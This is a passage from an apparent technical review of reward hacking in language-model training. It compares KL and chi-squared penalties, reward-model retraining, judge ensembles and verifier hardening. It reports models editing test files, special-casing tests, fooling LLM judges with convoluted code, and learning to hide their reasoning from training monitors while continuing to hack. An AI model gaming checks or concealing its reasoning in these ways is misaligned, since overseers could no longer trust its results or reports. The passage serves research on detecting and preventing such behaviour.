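| 1.15 nats | 39% | 1.5 |
| 0.46 nats | 21% | 1.0 |

The penalty restrains both behaviours gradually, and no budget blocks the exploit while letting length drift freely. The two behaviours differ in the harm they do. If answers with the exploit are worthless, a budget of 2.3 nats can waste 64% of the model's answers. If each standard deviation of padding lowers quality by 0.2, as in the earlier example, the same budget lets padding lower quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. A developer who knows the starting frequency and the harm can work out how tight the penalty should be without deciding whether either failure is extremal.

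With a pass/fail reward, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same share of hacks among its passing responses to each prompt as the starting model, at any penalty strength. Actual training can favour hacks, in which case a penalty could preserve some correct answers by stopping the shift toward hacks early. But Moya and colleagues prove that regularization alone can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

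### KL penalties in practice and in theory

Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a language model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold reward settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which they compare to early stopping. At a given distance, it also raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. They warn that these penalty results could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They ran their other experiments without a penalty.

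Early stopping would follow from Garrabrant's advice for extremal Goodhart. But it helps whenever quality rises and then falls, whatever the cause, so its success wouldn't confirm the extremal label.

Heavy-tailed error can make the penalty useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting model, then for any target M and any budget ε above zero there is a policy whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence is below ε. Their construction raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, which lifts the average by at least about c. The cost is roughly

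(c/t) · log( c / (t · P(U > t)) )

and it shrinks to zero as t grows, because the logarithm of a heavy tail changes more slowly than t.

For example, suppose the score U has P(U > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. A policy whose responses score above 10,000 one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Picking the better of two responses gives a larger divergence, 0.19 nats. If the score were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require 200 nats. When quality has a light tail, a divergence of 0.01 nats can barely change average quality, so nearly all of the increase in score is error.

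This theorem covers the case where error and quality are independent, which is regressional by definition, though it doesn't require independence. If the error is independent and light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. Whether to weaken the penalty therefore depends on the error's tail, but the regressional label applies to both light-tailed and heavy-tailed error. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but it can distort the goal. In their example, a stock-trading agent with limited rewards would have no incentive to account for its largest gains and losses.

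### A penalty with a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's responses, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare response becomes common.

Their guarantee has a short derivation. Rescale the proxy and the goal so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and call them u and v. If their correlation is r, then u − rv has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of u − rv by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives

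gain in v ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in u − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

This holds whatever the shape of the tails, as long as the variances are finite, and whether or not error depends on quality.

The bound also allows a large drop in correctness when the correlation is high. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are correct, 2% are hacks, and a verifier passes exactly these 42%. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.96 with correctness. If the model switches entirely to the hacks, every response passes, and χ² is 1/0.02 − 1, or 49. The bound then allows correctness to fall by up to 41 percentage points, and it actually falls by 40.

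Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a chat model and in several simulated environments. In one environment, a robot is meant to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. In another, a program gives insulin to a simulated diabetic, and the proxy puts too much weight on its cost. The table shows the median true reward.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
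| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model, learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

Occupancy is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. It matters in long tasks because giving slightly less insulin at every step can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chat model that gives a single response, penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing actions.

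Without a penalty, the chat model's true reward fell well below its starting value, which is more consistent with a biased reward than with independent noise. Either penalty prevented the fall. Their scores, 16.81 and 16.94, differ by less than the spread between runs, and neither is far above the starting policy's score. The penalized policies were compared with an unpenalized policy, not with one stopped early, so the result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues.

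Standing in the sprinkler is hard gaming of a programmed reward, and penalties helped there too. Chi-squared divergence doesn't single out exploits either. Making the 1% exploit certain produces a divergence of 99, but so does giving only the longest 1% of answers, which are on average 2.7 standard deviations longer than usual. All the rewards in the table are for the best penalty strength tested. The theory suggests a strength of σ_U · √(1 − r²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy, but a developer can't calculate r without some measurement of the goal.

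### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The taxonomy's most specific prediction about a remedy concerns retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues suppose that a developer collects new comparisons k times during training, and that each round covers an equal part of the total distance d. Adding up their formula for reinforcement learning over the rounds gives

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

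so retraining adds βd log k to the gold reward. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds would give about 1.4 more than one. The α term doesn't change. Since they associate α with regressional Goodhart and β mostly with extremal Goodhart, they conclude that fresh labels help against the extremal part only.

However, the derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round, so it already assumes its conclusion about α. Adding new comparisons to the old ones should also average out some of the reward model's noise, which would be a remedy for regressional Goodhart.

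In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a language model of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. After one round, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats, but it stayed positive after four rounds when each round restarted the language model from its original checkpoint. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained whatever they changed.

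A logarithm predicts smaller gains in later rounds. At a fixed total distance, the second round should add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. But the formula assumes that distances add up from round to round, which they don't if the language model restarts each time. When the model continued from the previous round, which fits the assumption better, retraining often failed to help it recover. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the model's responses becoming less varied.

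Using only the newest comparisons, without increasing the total number, gave a large improvement, which suggests that the first reward model lacked data on the kind of responses the language model had begun to write. Keeping the old comparisons too worked even better, so quantity also mattered. "Missing coverage" and "too little data" describe these two effects more directly than "extremal" and "regressional" do. Neither newer comparisons nor more of them would correct for raters who like flattery, a problem that can't be studied in an experiment with a gold model.

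### Closer proxies and averaged judges

Garrabrant recommends addressing regressional Goodhart with a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges of different accuracy that decide whether a response meets a list of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. During training on medical and scientific questions, the reward from the weaker judge rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Agreement of around 80% on ordinary responses therefore poorly predicted how much of the later gain would be real.

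Greater accuracy doesn't always help, either. Zhang's much larger test suites barely improved performance on unseen tasks. The repairs that Li and colleagues compared had very different results even when they removed the same number of errors, so which errors remain can matter more than the overall correlation.

Averaging several reward models tests more directly whether error behaves like noise. Suppose half of the error variance is specific to each model and the other half is shared. Averaging four models reduces the variance from 1 to 0.625, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. If soft gaming came from independent noise, a large enough ensemble would nearly eliminate it.

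Combining reward models doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with four language models from different developers as judges. The averaged reward was smoother, but the trained model still learned to produce responses that fooled the judges in general. Wolf and colleagues also found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no clear improvement on using the latest one, though larger reward models benefited more.

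The regressional label would have been a poor guide to remedies here unless it specified whether the judges shared their errors. The bias corrections by Fein and colleagues are another example. They worked for length but failed for flattery, though both biases are commonly read as regressional.

### Repairing a verifier

The causal label predicts the remedy better when agents edit tests. A developer who asks what else could cause a pass will notice that the program under test can write to the test files. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) begins with this problem. Its method copies only the expected outputs of the agent's work into a fresh sandbox and runs the verifier there, so the agent can't alter the verifier's inputs or dependencies. Weaker AI models then help strengthen the verifier further. On three benchmarks, attacks by stronger agents succeeded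 less often against the hardened verifiers, with little loss of legitimate solutions.

Garrabrant's other remedy for causal Goodhart is to select instead of intervening. Best-of-n does this, so it can't edit its tests or learn to pad its answers, but it reached a lower peak gold reward than reinforcement learning in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Separating the verifier doesn't prevent special-casing. Preventing it requires test inputs that the program hasn't seen. Helff and colleagues used this remedy when they renamed their train puzzles, and training on the renamed puzzles kept shortcuts from developing. *Multi-step SWE* applies the same idea to software that processes Ethereum transactions, by changing account balances and transaction limits in the public tests. It also tests each new requirement with cases that the previous version of the program fails, so submitting unchanged code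 earns nothing.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives an example of a missing check in a verifier that relies partly on a language model's judgement. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code in its answers, which led the judge to accept wrong ones. The exploit stopped after the researchers added a general check on style. The failure could be called extremal or adversarial, because the agent exploited a learned judge with text unlike a normal answer. But the idea of checking style would have come from reading a few of the answers, not from either label.

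The evidence for secrecy is mixed. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench nearly eliminated hacking, but it also made models worse at the solvable tasks. The hardened verifiers reduced the success even of agents that knew about the verifier. Simplicity did not prevent gaming on the train puzzles, where models exploited the original check, the simpler of the two.

Repairing a verifier can also make it reject correct solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote to close known gaps rejected the reference solution. Training on such tests would penalize correct code, so developers need to run each new test on a known solution first.

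Some hacking continues after repairs. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team removed several known leaks, such as access to the original fix. The model then gained less extra reward from the leaks but kept looking for shortcuts, so the team added a monitor that examined its actions during training and corrected the reward for suspicious passes. Rogero notes that this kind of monitoring reduces hacking without eliminating it, and that basing part of the reward on a monitor of the model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack.

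Rogero also describes a remedy that does not follow from any of the four labels. Developers can tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. This is meant to stop hacking from spreading into other bad behaviour, such as deception, because a model with permission to hack is still following instructions.

### Predictions from a description of the fault

Direct descriptions such as "accepts too much", "the tests are writable" or "the judges share a bias" can also support predictions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this on tasks whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. It compares seven verifiers, each with a single known fault at one stage of the reward calculation. Training on one that accepted too much produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. Models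 hacked another over-accepting verifier, which had a different structure, even more. In both cases, knowing that the verifier accepted too much was enough to predict the direction of the effect.

The audit of coding environments made a similar prediction for individual tasks. It flagged a task if an AI model could find a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches for 28 tasks. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. In a separate set of training data, 19.4% of 873 runs passed with a patch that behaved wrongly in a case the task described. Many of these patches may be honest mistakes, so the figures measure gaps in the tests rather than how often models cheat. Developers can still use them to choose which tests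 to repair without deciding whether the gaps are regressional or extremal.

Someone has to find a fault before they can describe it directly, and the labels can help with the search. The causal label is a reason to check what the model can write to, and the extremal label is a reason to check which kinds of response the training data lack. The adversarial label is a reason to attack a verifier before training starts. *Multi-step SWE* did this with submissions meant to pass without doing the work.

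Once a fault is known, though, its description has predicted the effective remedy better than its label has. Gao and colleagues' prediction about retraining is the best case for the labels. Experiments support the part about fresh comparisons, but a developer could have predicted that just from knowing that the reward model had never seen the new responses. The other part, that retraining leaves regressional error unchanged, does depend on the taxonomy, but it is still an assumption.
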